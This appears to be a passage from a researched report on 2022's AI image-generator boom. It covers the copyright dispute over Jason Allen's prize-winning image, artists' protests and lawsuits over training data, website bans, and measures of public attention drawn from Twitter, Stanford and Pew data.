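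The legal argument depends on how much of the picture came from Allen. Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, but others are free to use the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies only an idea. The Office cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve pictures of a green ceramic owl, each with a different shape, shade and eyes. Since the same words led to twelve designs, they didn't determine any one of them. The Office compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one.

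Allen relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the photographer Napoleon Sarony's copyright in a picture, even though a machine had recorded it. In his August 2025 motion, which IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* summarises, he also argues that artists have always benefited from results they did not foresee. The Copyright Office replies that Sarony had arranged the pose, costume and light himself, while Allen does not claim to have specified the number of figures or where the light came from. The Office's argument seems stronger for the unedited picture. Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts also weakens his case, because he has little other evidence that his words controlled the details.

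The more control Allen can prove in his dispute with the Office, the less the picture shows about what Midjourney could do for an ordinary user. If the Office is right that Midjourney supplied nearly all of the expression, more of the credit for the win belongs to the generator, or to luck. The Office also notes that newer models, released from early 2025, let users revise a picture in plain English. It argues that with Midjourney in 2022, Allen could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again.

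Allen sued in September 2024, and both sides have since asked the judge for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of an image. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains that this leaves open how much a human must contribute. Allen's case was still pending on 28 May, when the law firm Faegre Drinker suggested in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) that it might provide guidance on that question. Another law firm, McBrayer, had expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year, but a later article, Myers's *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (2026), still describes the suit as pending.

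## Artists' protests against image generators

Some of the people who attacked Jason Allen's prize objected to the way companies had trained their generators, or feared for artists' jobs. Professional artists had begun making similar complaints a few weeks before the fair. By December their protest images dominated the trending page of ArtStation, a site where many illustrators for games and films show their portfolios. Most protests in 2022 followed wider access to generators, news about training data or a website's decision, and none clearly followed a new record in picture quality. But the artists may have been reacting to a real change, because generators became fast and cheap enough that year to compete for some of their work.

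| Date in 2022 | Event | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | RJ Palmer's warning on Twitter | An apparently new ability and a claim about training data |
| September | Greg Rutkowski's complaint about his name in prompts | New access |
| 14 September | Launch of a search tool for training images | A discovery about training data |
| September | Bans by art and stock-image sites | New access and legal doubts |
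| 13 December | ArtStation protest | A platform's decision |

### Palmer's warning

RJ Palmer, a concept artist known for his Pokémon art, wrote that a new generator seemed able to make art that "looks 100% human made" and that he was "extremely concerned". *Cyborg art* (Waite, 2022) reports that artists were still arguing under the post three days later. In the same thread, which the games site GamerBraves reproduced, Palmer wrote that this generator differed from others because it was trained on current working artists. He showed a picture in which the generator had apparently tried to copy an artist's logo, and added, "This thing wants our jobs".

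The generator was Stable Diffusion, which was still eight days from its open release. Just over a thousand researchers had the code, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also reports more than 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day. Most people who read Palmer's warning were therefore reacting to pictures they could not yet make, which fits a capability shock.

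However, the ability was less new than Palmer's post suggested. VQGAN-CLIP had imitated named artists in 2021, and DALL-E 2, which was already in beta, later outscored Stable Diffusion in the HEIM ratings. The claim about training data was probably more important. *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (Baio, 2022) and a later post pointed out that OpenAI had not released the hundreds of millions of captioned images behind DALL-E 2, while the team behind Stable Diffusion had been open about its sources. OpenAI may well have trained on working artists' images too, but outsiders couldn't check, so Stability AI was easier to criticise.

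Before Palmer raised the alarm, Karla Ortiz, an illustrator and concept artist, had published a "call to action" on Facebook on 30 July, according to a compilation of her posts by the bookseller Stuart Ng Books (2022). This was soon after the Midjourney and DALL-E 2 betas began, so some artists were worried even before Stable Diffusion was released to researchers.

### What the open release changed

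Until August, the strongest public generators ran on their companies' computers, and those companies could refuse prompts, raise prices or remove features. Stability AI then gave away the weights of Stable Diffusion, so users could run the model without asking anyone. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some home computers had. The company also offered a website, DreamStudio, for people whose computers couldn't run it.

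Stable Diffusion's licence also allowed commercial use, so other companies could build the model into their products. Baio reported that NightCafe and a test version of Midjourney had done so within days. NightCafe gave its customers a list of artists' names to add to their prompts, including the living artists Greg Rutkowski and Simon Stålenhag. These customers could already generate images with VQGAN-CLIP, so Stable Diffusion changed the pictures they could make more than it changed their access to image generators.

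Stability AI included a filter against sexual images in Stable Diffusion, but users could easily switch it off. The model could also draw recognisable celebrities, which DALL-E 2 and Midjourney restricted. Two days after the model's release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual pictures made with it.

An open release is also hard to reverse. In November 2022, Stability AI released a second version that no longer responded to requests for a picture "in the style of" particular artists. Fortune (2022) reported that this came from a change in how the tool encoded data, and that the company had not filtered the artists out of its training pictures. But people who already had the first version could keep it. Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that after Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work, somebody made a generator specifically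 to imitate him.

### Rutkowski's name and Mengert's style

Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints dragons and battles for fantasy games, became the best-known case because his name worked so well in prompts. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reported that users of Stable Diffusion had typed his name 93,000 times, according to Lexica, a search engine for the model's pictures. That is only about 5 per cent of the number of images beta testers made each day, but Lexica presumably saw only part of what people made. Rutkowski later claimed more than 400,000 uses since September 2022, PC Gamer reported, but neither figure measures how much work he lost.

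He complained of several kinds of harm. In an interview for Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying*, he said that someone could use his name to make a picture in five seconds, while an illustration for a game takes him 20 to 40 hours. People had also signed generated pictures with his name, which confused his fans. He had told a reporter in September 2022 that he probably wouldn't be able to find his own work online because there was so much AI art. This harm depends more on the number of imitations than on their quality, since they can bury an artist's work in search results even if no client would buy them. The immediate trigger for his complaint was that thousands of people could suddenly use his name in a capable generator.

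At first, Stable Diffusion could imitate only artists whose work appeared often in its training data. That changed with DreamBooth, a method that Google researchers announced on 26 August. It continues the training of a finished generator on a few pictures of a subject, three to five in Google's work, paired with a chosen label. The generator can then use what it learned when a prompt includes that label. Google released no code because it feared misuse, but an engineer at Amazon published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later. He could do this because Stability AI had released the model's weights, which DreamBooth has to adjust.

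Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) describes how Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, retrained Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles. The retraining took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu then published the model for anyone to use, with her name as the label. He had not known her work before, but was helping another user who had tried to imitate it and got poor results.

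Mengert called the model "invasive" and said she would have refused permission. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures, because they belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House. Kalu took her name off the model within minutes of Baio telling him how she felt. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

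This case involved a new ability as well as new access. In August 2022 a famous painter could expect imitators, but by the end of October, for the price of a coffee, someone could imitate any artist who had a few dozen pictures online.

### Searching the training data

Few artists who suspected that a company had used their work could check. Stability AI's sources were public in principle, but they came in huge files that most people couldn't open. In late August, Baio and Simon Willison built a website for searching about 12 million of the training images, or 0.5 per cent of the 2.3 billion on which Stable Diffusion first trained. If their sample had been random, an artist with ten pictures in the full set would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding at least one.

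On 14 September, a group called Spawning launched Have I Been Trained?, a website for searching all 5.85 billion images in the LAION-5B collection, according to DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed To Art-Generating*. Artists could type in a name and see the matching pictures. A match did not prove that Stable Diffusion had been trained on a picture, because its developers had used less than half of the collection. But artists with a general suspicion that their work had been used could now identify particular works in the collection, and this did not depend on any improvement in the generators.

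The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who co-founded Spawning, did not oppose AI art. They wrote in Herndon Dryhurst Studio's *Infinite Images and the latent camera* (2022) that they had worked "for many months" with the first DALL-E, which OpenAI never opened to the public. They wanted artists to choose whether companies trained AI on their work. Dryhurst told Inverse that developers of popular AI tools had responded sympathetically, and that he hoped they would honour a database of artists' wishes.

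### Why websites banned generated pictures

The websites that banned AI-generated art in September 2022 gave different reasons. Newgrounds, a site for animation and art, revised its rules to ban generated art but still allowed an AI background behind a character that the artist had drawn. Knight's *AI-generated images are drawing bans from some art communities* reports that Fur Affinity, a site for art of human-like animals, followed on 5 September because it thought the pictures lacked artistic merit, and that the art site InkBlot joined five days later. Fur Affinity also objected that generators "sample other artists' work", as quoted in Flayrah's *Fur Affinity bans artworks generated by artificial intelligence programs*. The chief executive of the photography site PurplePort explained its ban by saying that machine-made images did not contain enough human input, according to Hyperallergic's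 *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, announced its ban on 21 September. According to Engadget's *Getty Images bans AI-generated art over copyright concerns*, its chief executive said the site had only an "extremely limited" amount of AI material. Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* (2022) attributes the ban to Getty's legal position. American law largely protects a site that hosts users' pictures if it removes infringing ones on request. But Getty selects and licenses its pictures and promises customers that they won't face copyright claims for using them, so it might have to pay if a generated picture was too close to somebody's photograph. Its competitor Shutterstock had apparently begun removing AI images even earlier.

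The art sites had more reason to worry about volume and fairness than about better pictures, because anyone could now make pictures faster than an artist could draw them. InkBlot and Fur Affinity both named Craiyon in their bans, even though its blurry pictures were unlikely to replace a professional illustrator. Uncertainty over copyright was enough reason for Getty's ban.

### The ArtStation protest

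Users of image generators often added "trending on Artstation" to their prompts to get polished digital art, as The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) explains. The phrase could work because the generators' training data linked those words to artists' pictures. In early December, AI images also began to appear on ArtStation's homepage, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022).

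The ArtStation protest grew from an image by the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov, which showed the letters "AI" under a red prohibition sign. On 5 December, Nanitchkov complained on Twitter that companies had built AI art on stolen work, according to Edwards's *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*. The illustrator Nicholas Kole saw that another artist's post of the image on ArtStation was slipping down the page while an AI picture stayed popular. He told Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* that he posted the same image to keep it visible and invited others to join him. The image spread across the site from 13 December, and within a week users had uploaded it thousands of times, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*.

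Kole wanted ArtStation, a site for professional portfolios, to adopt a clear policy against AI images, while others asked only for labels. ArtStation replied the next day that its rules did not prohibit the use of AI, though it encouraged users to be open about their process. It also said that companies might be infringing its users' rights by collecting their pictures for training. Its owner, Epic Games, denied agreeing to any such collection. By 26 December, ArtStation was filtering the protest images out of its feed, saying that mass posting broke its terms and made the site harder to use.

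A platform's decision about what to allow and display therefore triggered the protests. A sudden gain in capability is a less likely cause, because the most recent change to Stable Diffusion, its second version, had made it harder to imitate artists a few weeks earlier. But access was still growing. Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into stylised portraits, ranked first in the American App Store that week. Many people who had never written a prompt could now see and buy pictures that artists believed companies had built on their work.

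### Why there was no such protest in 2021

The previous year offers a rough test of these explanations. If a free tool that could imitate named artists were enough to cause a mass protest, artists should have protested against VQGAN-CLIP in 2021. Newgrounds did ban pictures made with Artbreeder, another AI image tool, that year, but one website's rule is hardly comparable to the protests of 2022.

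Artists may not have protested in 2021 because they didn't know their work was being used. Far fewer people had seen generated pictures then, and the training data were hard to search. This supports the visibility explanation. The imitations of 2021 may also have done little harm because they were too abstract and too slow to make. Both reasons can be true, and the second deserves more weight than it gets in the visibility explanation.

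An imitation threatens an artist's income only if a client would accept it and can get it more cheaply than by hiring the artist. Suppose a client needs on average 1/p pictures to find an acceptable one, where p is the share of acceptable pictures, and that each takes g seconds to generate and r seconds to review. Then

Average time to an acceptable picture = (g + r) ÷ p

Rutkowski needs at least 20 hours for an illustration. If a client takes ten seconds to review each picture, they could generate and review about 76 pictures in that time with VQGAN-CLIP, which takes 935 seconds per picture on a free user's card. They could get through 4,800 with Stable Diffusion, which takes five seconds per picture by Rutkowski's figure. To beat him on time, VQGAN-CLIP would have to produce an acceptable picture at least once in 76 tries, and Stable Diffusion only once in 4,800. Even on the faster card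 that VQGAN-CLIP's makers tested, it would need a success rate 13 times as high as Stable Diffusion's.

This calculation leaves out money, the quality of Rutkowski's work and the changes a client may ask for. It also understates how competitive VQGAN-CLIP was, because an hour of computer time costs much less than an hour of a painter's time. Still, it shows how artists could be right that they faced a new threat, even though the ability behind it was old. Stable Diffusion was much faster, and its fantasy scenes were more coherent than the typical picture of 2021, so the number of tries needed probably fell as well. The gain came partly from a better model and partly from free access to it.

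### What artists objected to

Artists' statements suggest that some of their objections had little to do with image quality. Mengert thought that the model trained on her work copied brush textures and colours, which she considered the most superficial part of art, but struggled with the expressive characters that clients hired her to draw. She still objected to it, above all because it carried her name. Kole told Vice that AI images came from "data mined from the labor of real humans". A concept artist in the games industry, writing in AI Business' *Rage Against the (Text-to-Image AI) Machine* (2022), was also mainly concerned about the training data and reported feeling mostly "used".

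Rutkowski emphasized competition more, telling a reporter in 2022 that AI art was "starting to look like a threat to our careers", as My Modern Met reported. But he later called himself lucky to work for fantasy game companies whose art directors valued human work. His fear was largely for the future and for other artists.

The strongest evidence of a motive to replace artists came from Kalu, who had trained a model on artists' work. He wanted to make comic books but lacked the drawing skills, and he admitted to Baio that his model "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". He still thought the training was legal and the technology inevitable. It's unclear whether he would otherwise have paid an illustrator, since he might not have been able to afford one.

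These people spoke out because they were angry or because a journalist called them, so their interviews can't show how common each objection was among artists. A larger study, *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), compared 207 TikTok posts of AI paintings with 210 of human paintings, using software to estimate the mood of almost 82,000 comments and group them by topic. Comments on the AI paintings were more negative, and "perceived theft of art" was one of seven reasons the team identified. Others were "hyperrealistic quality" and "failure to meet expectations", so some viewers disliked AI pictures for being too convincing and others for being not good enough. The study shows that the artists' complaint had reached the public, but it can't show what artists thought in 2022, because TikTok users are mostly not professional artists. The team also collected its data after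 the protests, which may have taught commenters to think of AI art as theft.

Objections about consent fit the visibility explanation fairly well, since companies had been training on pictures from the web since at least 2021 and artists reacted once they could see it. Objections about competition are more closely tied to progress in the generators, because they depend on how good and cheap the imitations were. The two kinds of objection are connected, as few people would have bothered to retrain a generator on Mengert's work if the results had been useless.

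### The lawsuits

In January 2023, Ortiz and two other artists, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in federal court in California. They argue that copying their pictures for training infringed their copyright and that the trained model contains copies in some form. In August 2024 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead without deciding whether they were correct.

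The second argument is harder to prove. By Kalu's figures, the finished model takes up about four gigabytes, or less than two bytes for each of its 2.3 billion training images, which is far too little to store even a thumbnail of each. But this is an average, and a model could still memorise some pictures that occur many times in its training data. A garbled signature in a generated picture, like the logo Palmer pointed out, is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, since a generator trained on many signed paintings may have learned to put a scribble in the corner.

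Getty also sued Stability AI in 2023, alleging "brazen infringement" of its collection "on a staggering scale" (Fortune, 2023). During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, reasoning that a model that doesn't store the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty won only a limited part of its trademark claim, because Stable Diffusion had sometimes reproduced its watermark.

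The copyright claims would have been much the same for a worse generator, since they concern what a company copied and what its model contains. Getty did not object to selling machine-made pictures. In September 2023 it launched a generator trained on its own library, and its chief executive told customers that it "wasn't trained on the open internet with stolen imagery".

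## Press coverage and online attention in 2022

Crazes, prizes and protests show that many people cared about AI pictures in 2022, but counts of posts and searches are better evidence of how many cared and what first caught their attention. These counts suggest that attention grew most when people could use the generators, though the largest count can't cleanly separate the unveiling of DALL-E 2 from its opening to the public. They also suggest that the surge was smaller than it seemed to the people caught up in it.

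### Three million posts on Twitter

For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues searched for English posts that named any of fifteen AI tools between 1 January 2019 and 26 March 2023. Excluding retweets, they found 5.1 million posts from almost 1.5 million accounts. They then cleaned the data in five steps.

1. They removed posts in which a tool's name appeared only in the name of a user.
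2. They removed posts about a tool from before its release date.
3. They dropped search terms that produced few posts.
4. They read 100 posts for each search term and dropped most of the terms that often meant something else.
5. They checked the 127,547 most active users with Botometer, a program that detects automated accounts, and removed 872,893 posts by 13,315 likely bots.

Removing likely bots left 3,065,972 posts by 1,082,092 users. The likely bots made up less than 1 per cent of the accounts but had written about a sixth of the posts first collected, which is a good reason to distrust raw post counts as a measure of online excitement.

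The table gives the results for the image generators. The last column shows each count divided by the number of days from the listed release date to the end of the collection.

| Generator | Release date used | Posts kept | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 950 |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,070 |
| DALL-E | 5 January 2021 | 139,103 | 170 |
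| DALL-E 2 | 20 July 2022 | 105,270 | 420 |
| Craiyon | 21 April 2022 | 34,465 | 100 |

Of the five image generators, Midjourney drew the most posts, but its count starts five months before Stable Diffusion's, and Stable Diffusion drew slightly more posts per day. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, drew 1,751,065 posts in under four months, twice as many as all five image generators together.

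The release dates are the main problem with using these figures to explain 2022. The team generally used the date of a beta test, so it listed DALL-E 2 under 20 July, when OpenAI began inviting a million people, although OpenAI had unveiled the model on 6 April. The second cleaning step therefore removed posts that named DALL-E 2 during the fifteen weeks between those dates, when people could see its pictures but hardly anyone could make them. Those weeks would have been the most useful for distinguishing a capability shock from a visibility shock.

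Some of that spring's excited posts about DALL-E 2 are probably counted in the row for DALL-E, released in 2021, because many people left off the "2". The team found the two names so mixed up that it combined them in its analysis. Cleaning removed 46 per cent of the posts about DALL-E 2 and 49 per cent of those about Stable Diffusion, but the team doesn't break these losses down by step.

Other start dates distort the counts in different ways. Midjourney's count begins almost four months before its public beta. Craiyon's begins nine months after the first DALL-E Mini demo, so it omits the period when the demo was new and little discussed. Craiyon's total is probably also too low for the months it covers, since people who mistook Craiyon for OpenAI's model would have called it DALL-E, and others may have posted its pictures without naming any tool.

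Given these reservations, the counts are only slight evidence that access affected online attention more than measured quality did. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could use by the end of August, each drew more than twice as many posts per day as DALL-E 2, although Stable Diffusion scored below DALL-E 2 in the HEIM ratings. However, the other DALL-E row includes an unknown number of posts about DALL-E 2, and counting them under DALL-E 2 would narrow the gap.

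### Why illustrators stood out

Miyazaki and colleagues also examined who was posting and in what mood. They searched users' profiles for thirty common occupations and had a language model estimate how likely each post was to be positive, neutral or negative. The score for a post is the first probability minus the last:

Sentiment = P(positive) − P(negative)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The team averaged each person's posts before averaging across people, so that a few prolific users would not dominate. They then compared the result with the usual mood of people in the same occupation.

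Most occupations were more positive about AI tools than about their usual topics, and image generators got a warmer reception than chatbots. Illustrators were the most negative group by a wide margin. The team sorted illustrators' posts by topic and found that the main complaints were copyright and the use of artists' work for training. These posts are better evidence of what illustrators thought than a handful of interviews, because journalists did not choose whose views to include. The language model was fairly reliable but far from perfect. It scored 0.77 out of 1 when the team checked it against 99 posts that people had labelled.

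One result seems to point the other way, but it may well be due to chance. The team collected older and newer posts from 100 users in each occupation and found that illustrators became more positive about AI in general immediately after they first mentioned one of the tools. If the change is real, it suggests that illustrators admired the tools' output at first and turned against it when the copyright dispute began. That would be evidence for a capability shock, since even the harshest critics would have been impressed initially. However, the team tested thirty occupations and found three significant changes, at a threshold where chance alone would produce one or two.

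### What the peaks followed

A second count, in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), covers all of 2022, including the months before a release. The report used 2.74 million social media posts analysed by the monitoring company NetBase Quid to chart how much of the online conversation about AI concerned particular models.

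| Months of 2022 | DALL-E | Stable Diffusion | ChatGPT | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 0% | – | – | – |
| April to June | 1% | – | – | DALL-E 2 unveiled; Craiyon craze |
| July to September | 3% | 19% | – | Three generators open; state fair prize |
| October to December | 2% | 19% | 52% | ArtStation protest; ChatGPT released |

The DALL-E column covers both versions. Its share tripled in the quarter when OpenAI gave a million people access, rather than the quarter when the company unveiled the model. The chart rounds to whole percentages, so the true increase could be anything from less than double to sevenfold. Stable Diffusion accounted for 19 per cent of the conversation in a quarter that ended less than six weeks after its open release.

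In the last quarter, Stable Diffusion's share of the conversation rises from 19 to about 40 per cent if ChatGPT is left out. Anyone with a suitable computer could already run the model by then, so the growth more likely came from the artists' protests, apps such as Lensa and the argument over the second version than from access.

Between April and June, 35 per cent of the conversation was about LaMDA, a Google chatbot, because a Google engineer had claimed that it was sentient. LaMDA drew this attention even though the public couldn't use it. Its peak also makes DALL-E's spring share look smaller, since the shares in each quarter are parts of the same total.

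The two counts differ on the relative size of the audiences. On Twitter, Stable Diffusion drew about as many posts as the two DALL-E models combined, while in the Stanford chart its share in the summer was more than six times DALL-E's. The counts cover different periods and websites, but the gap is wide enough that neither is reliable for an exact ranking. The Stanford chart also leaves out Midjourney and Craiyon.

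Miyazaki and colleagues found that Google searches for AI in general stayed roughly level until December 2022 and then rose quickly. The number of people using AI hashtags in a random sample of Twitter followed the same pattern. If image generators changed what the public thought about AI, the change had little effect on these measures.

However, Google told the South African newspaper George Herald (2023) that interest in artificial intelligence had reached a record in 2022, and that "ai generator" and "ai art" were among the top searches, each up more than 5,000 per cent. The two accounts are compatible. Few people had searched for "ai art" before, so even a modest number of searches would be a very large percentage increase. Google Trends also shows searches relative to their highest point, not as totals. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that worldwide searches about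 AI roughly tripled between the announcement of DALL-E 2's beta and February 2023. If February's level is 100, the old level is about 33, so a rise of a tenth during the summer would move the line by only three points and would be hidden by the increase after ChatGPT's arrival.

Manamina's *Popular AI Image Generators, “Midjourney” and “Stable Diffusion”* reports that more than 70 per cent of the people in Japan who searched for Stable Diffusion between June and September 2022 were men, and that people in their twenties and thirties searched most. An undated article on Columbia Engineering's website says that "Is Dall-E fake?" was one of the top questions linked to Google searches for OpenAI's generator. People are more likely to ask that about pictures they find astonishing and can't make themselves, so the question is a small sign that the quality of the pictures mattered before access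 did.

### Imagen, which Google announced and withheld

Google's Imagen is the closest thing to a control. When Google announced it on 23 May 2022, it had beaten DALL-E 2 in Google's own tests, but the public couldn't use it. If quality alone drove the surge of attention, Imagen should have attracted at least as much attention as DALL-E 2.

Google Research decided not to release Imagen because the developers feared misuse, according to the model's web page. They had also trained it partly on LAION-400M, a collection of pictures from the web that they knew contained pornography and racist slurs, and early checks found that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin. As with the first DALL-E, visitors to the page could only choose from preset options. Imagen's short menu let them put together 360 sentences, such as one describing an oil painting of a raccoon in a cowboy hat and a red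 shirt, playing a guitar on a beach.

When Google announced Imagen, 9to5Google (2022) reported the announcement and the decision to withhold the model the same day. In November, Google added Imagen to AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying experimental systems, where it would answer only "extremely limited requests", according to TechYes (2022). TechYes also judged Imagen's pictures equal in quality to those of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

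The wider reaction is difficult to measure because *imagen* is the Spanish word for "image". On the Stanford chart, Imagen has 5 per cent of the AI conversation between April and June, compared with DALL-E's 1 per cent. Much of Imagen's share is probably Spanish speakers discussing pictures, because it stays almost constant, at 4 per cent in the third quarter and about 4 per cent in the fourth if ChatGPT is left out. Interest in a news story is rarely so steady, while use of a common word would be. The chart would otherwise be the best available evidence of a capability shock, since Imagen drew more attention than DALL-E and was the better and less accessible model.

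Miyazaki and colleagues found 173,620 Twitter posts containing the word "Imagen". Only 2,805 remained after cleaning, and the team excluded those from its analysis too. The team had dated Imagen to its limited release on 2 November, so the cleaning also removed any real discussion of the model from the five months after its announcement.

Even if all 2,805 remaining posts were about Google's model, Imagen, they amount to only about 20 a day from November to March, compared with an average of 420 for DALL-E 2 after it opened. If the models were about equally good, access is the obvious reason for such a large difference. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Imagen was no longer news by November and DALL-E 2's average includes the excitement of its first weeks.

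Imagen set a new record in quality, but that was not enough to produce a lasting surge of interest, and its announcement sent some visitors to a rival, the free DALL-E Mini demo. This doesn't rule out the possibility that DALL-E 2's capabilities shocked people in April. Imagen came seven weeks later, when people had just got used to the idea that computers could make realistic pictures, so a somewhat better model would plausibly have surprised them less even if anyone could have used it.

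### How writers dated the change

*We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022) gave readers the fullest account of the pace of progress among articles from the time. The New York Times published the column on 24 August, two days after Stable Diffusion's release. Roose had been trying DALL-E 2 for a few days, at OpenAI's invitation. He told readers about the DALL-E of 2021 and presented image generation as part of ten years of progress in AI. He wrote that some of that progress had been "slow and steady" and that at other times it felt like "the flick of a switch", but he didn't say which description applied to DALL-E 2.

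Roose also gave a version of the visibility explanation in the column, writing that progress had mostly been obvious to insiders who followed research papers and that companies developed many of the biggest models behind closed doors. But he quoted Jack Clark, a co-chair of Stanford's AI Index, whose view was closer to the threshold argument. Clark thought that laypeople noticed the difference because the results had improved. He said people used to be impressed that a computer could write a sentence at all, and now they enjoyed reading what it wrote. Clark was talking about text, although the same could be said of pictures.

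Reporters covering individual announcements sometimes described gradual progress too. Before discussing DALL-E 2 and Imagen, SiliconANGLE's May article *Google details new cutting-edge image generation AI* (2022) said that researchers had developed several image-generating networks "over the past few years." Including this background is commendable because an article about a new record has little reason to mention earlier ones.

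PetaPixel's *DALL-E Creator is ‘Surprised’ at AI Image Generator’s Impact* (January 2023) stated that image generators "barely existed" at the beginning of 2022, although VQGAN-CLIP, Dream and GLIDE all existed by then. The statement fairly describes what most readers had heard of, and it shows how easily people mistake the date they discover a technology for the date it was invented. In the same article Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on DALL-E and knew all the earlier models, said he had expected the technology to become useful to consumers but "was still surprised by how quickly".

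Other writers emphasised how easy the tools were to use. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* compared using DALL-E 2 to using the Google search bar as if it were Photoshop. Its writer, who tested the system while most people were still waiting for an invitation, also laughed and swore at how good the pictures were.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made claims about both the ability and the reach of DALL-E 2. In a blog post, he presented its ability as a surprise, writing that people ten years earlier had expected AI to take over physical work first and creative work last, and that the opposite now seemed to be happening. He hoped a product would follow "this summer". In December he told MIT Technology Review that DALL-E 2 was the first AI technology to catch on with "regular people". This exaggerates its novelty, since VQGAN-CLIP had already been widely used.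 OpenAI itself was not widely known. Stewart found that before ChatGPT, Americans usually searched for the company less than for Blockbuster Video, a retailer that had closed in 2014.

A handful of articles can't show how most newspapers framed image generators, and researchers seem to have studied coverage of chatbots much more closely. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) analyses articles about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, from 703 news outlets. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) examines 10,902 headlines about ChatGPT and AI, in which the most common words mostly concerned big technology companies and copyright hardly appeared. Headlines about image generators may have been different, given how prominent artists' complaints were. A study that coded articles from 2021 and 2022 for whether they mentioned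 earlier generators would show how often the press presented image generation as new.

### People who had heard little or nothing

Many people also heard little or nothing about AI in 2022. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release and during the ArtStation protest. According to Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), 26 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, 59 per cent a little and 15 per cent nothing at all. People who had heard nothing about AI presumably didn't know about image generators, so the share who had never heard of them was probably well above 15 per cent.

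Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence*, which uses the same survey, describes public awareness of nine uses of AI as limited. Among people who had heard of programs that make pictures from typed words, 31 per cent considered them a major advance for the visual arts and 39 per cent a minor one. Among those who knew that AI could predict the structure of proteins, 59 per cent called it a major advance for medical research. The question about image generators concerned their value to art, so someone astonished by DALL-E 2 could still answer "minor".

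There is less evidence about how many people used image generators than about how many knew of them. Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 35 visitors to a public science event at a Finnish university in 2022. Twelve had tried an image generator. Seven of them had used DALL-E Mini, five DALL-E 2, three Dream and two Stable Diffusion. This order is consistent with people using the generators that were easiest to access, but with so few users, the difference between seven and five means very little.

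The visitors were probably more curious about technology than the average Finn, since they had come to hear about research and more than two thirds were students. Yet 23 of the 35 had never used an image generator, and 13 thought the programs worked by searching for existing pictures, for instance on Google. Those who had tried one rated the technology's future importance lower than those who hadn't.

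## How people who followed the research judged the pace

People who read the research papers knew about GLIDE four months before OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2. If 2022 looked sudden only because earlier models were hidden, these people should have been less surprised than everyone else. Some described a steady run of advances, but others who knew the field well still saw a jump. A public bet from that year suggests that even people who followed AI closely found the pace hard to judge.

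### Surprise among researchers

In October 2022 Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that the jump in image generation seemed fairly discontinuous to him. He expected diffusion to have as much influence as ResNet, a 2015 design that made much deeper neural networks practical. The simplest visibility explanation, that progress seemed sudden because people first saw it in web demos, doesn't fit him well, because he already knew the field. But the causes he described were more gradual. Diffusion had been gaining momentum, he wrote, and then researchers developed classifier-free guidance, which he understood to be the key piece. GLIDE already used it in December 2021. If Irpan was right about the cause, much of the jump had happened before most people noticed it.

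He also thought it was normal that so many models came out close together in 2022. He said that groups working on the same problem tend to reach the same ideas within a few months of each other, and that a model has usually existed for at least a month before its paper appears. Newcomers who saw DALL-E 2, Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion come out between April and August could easily have mistaken one advance for four separate ones.

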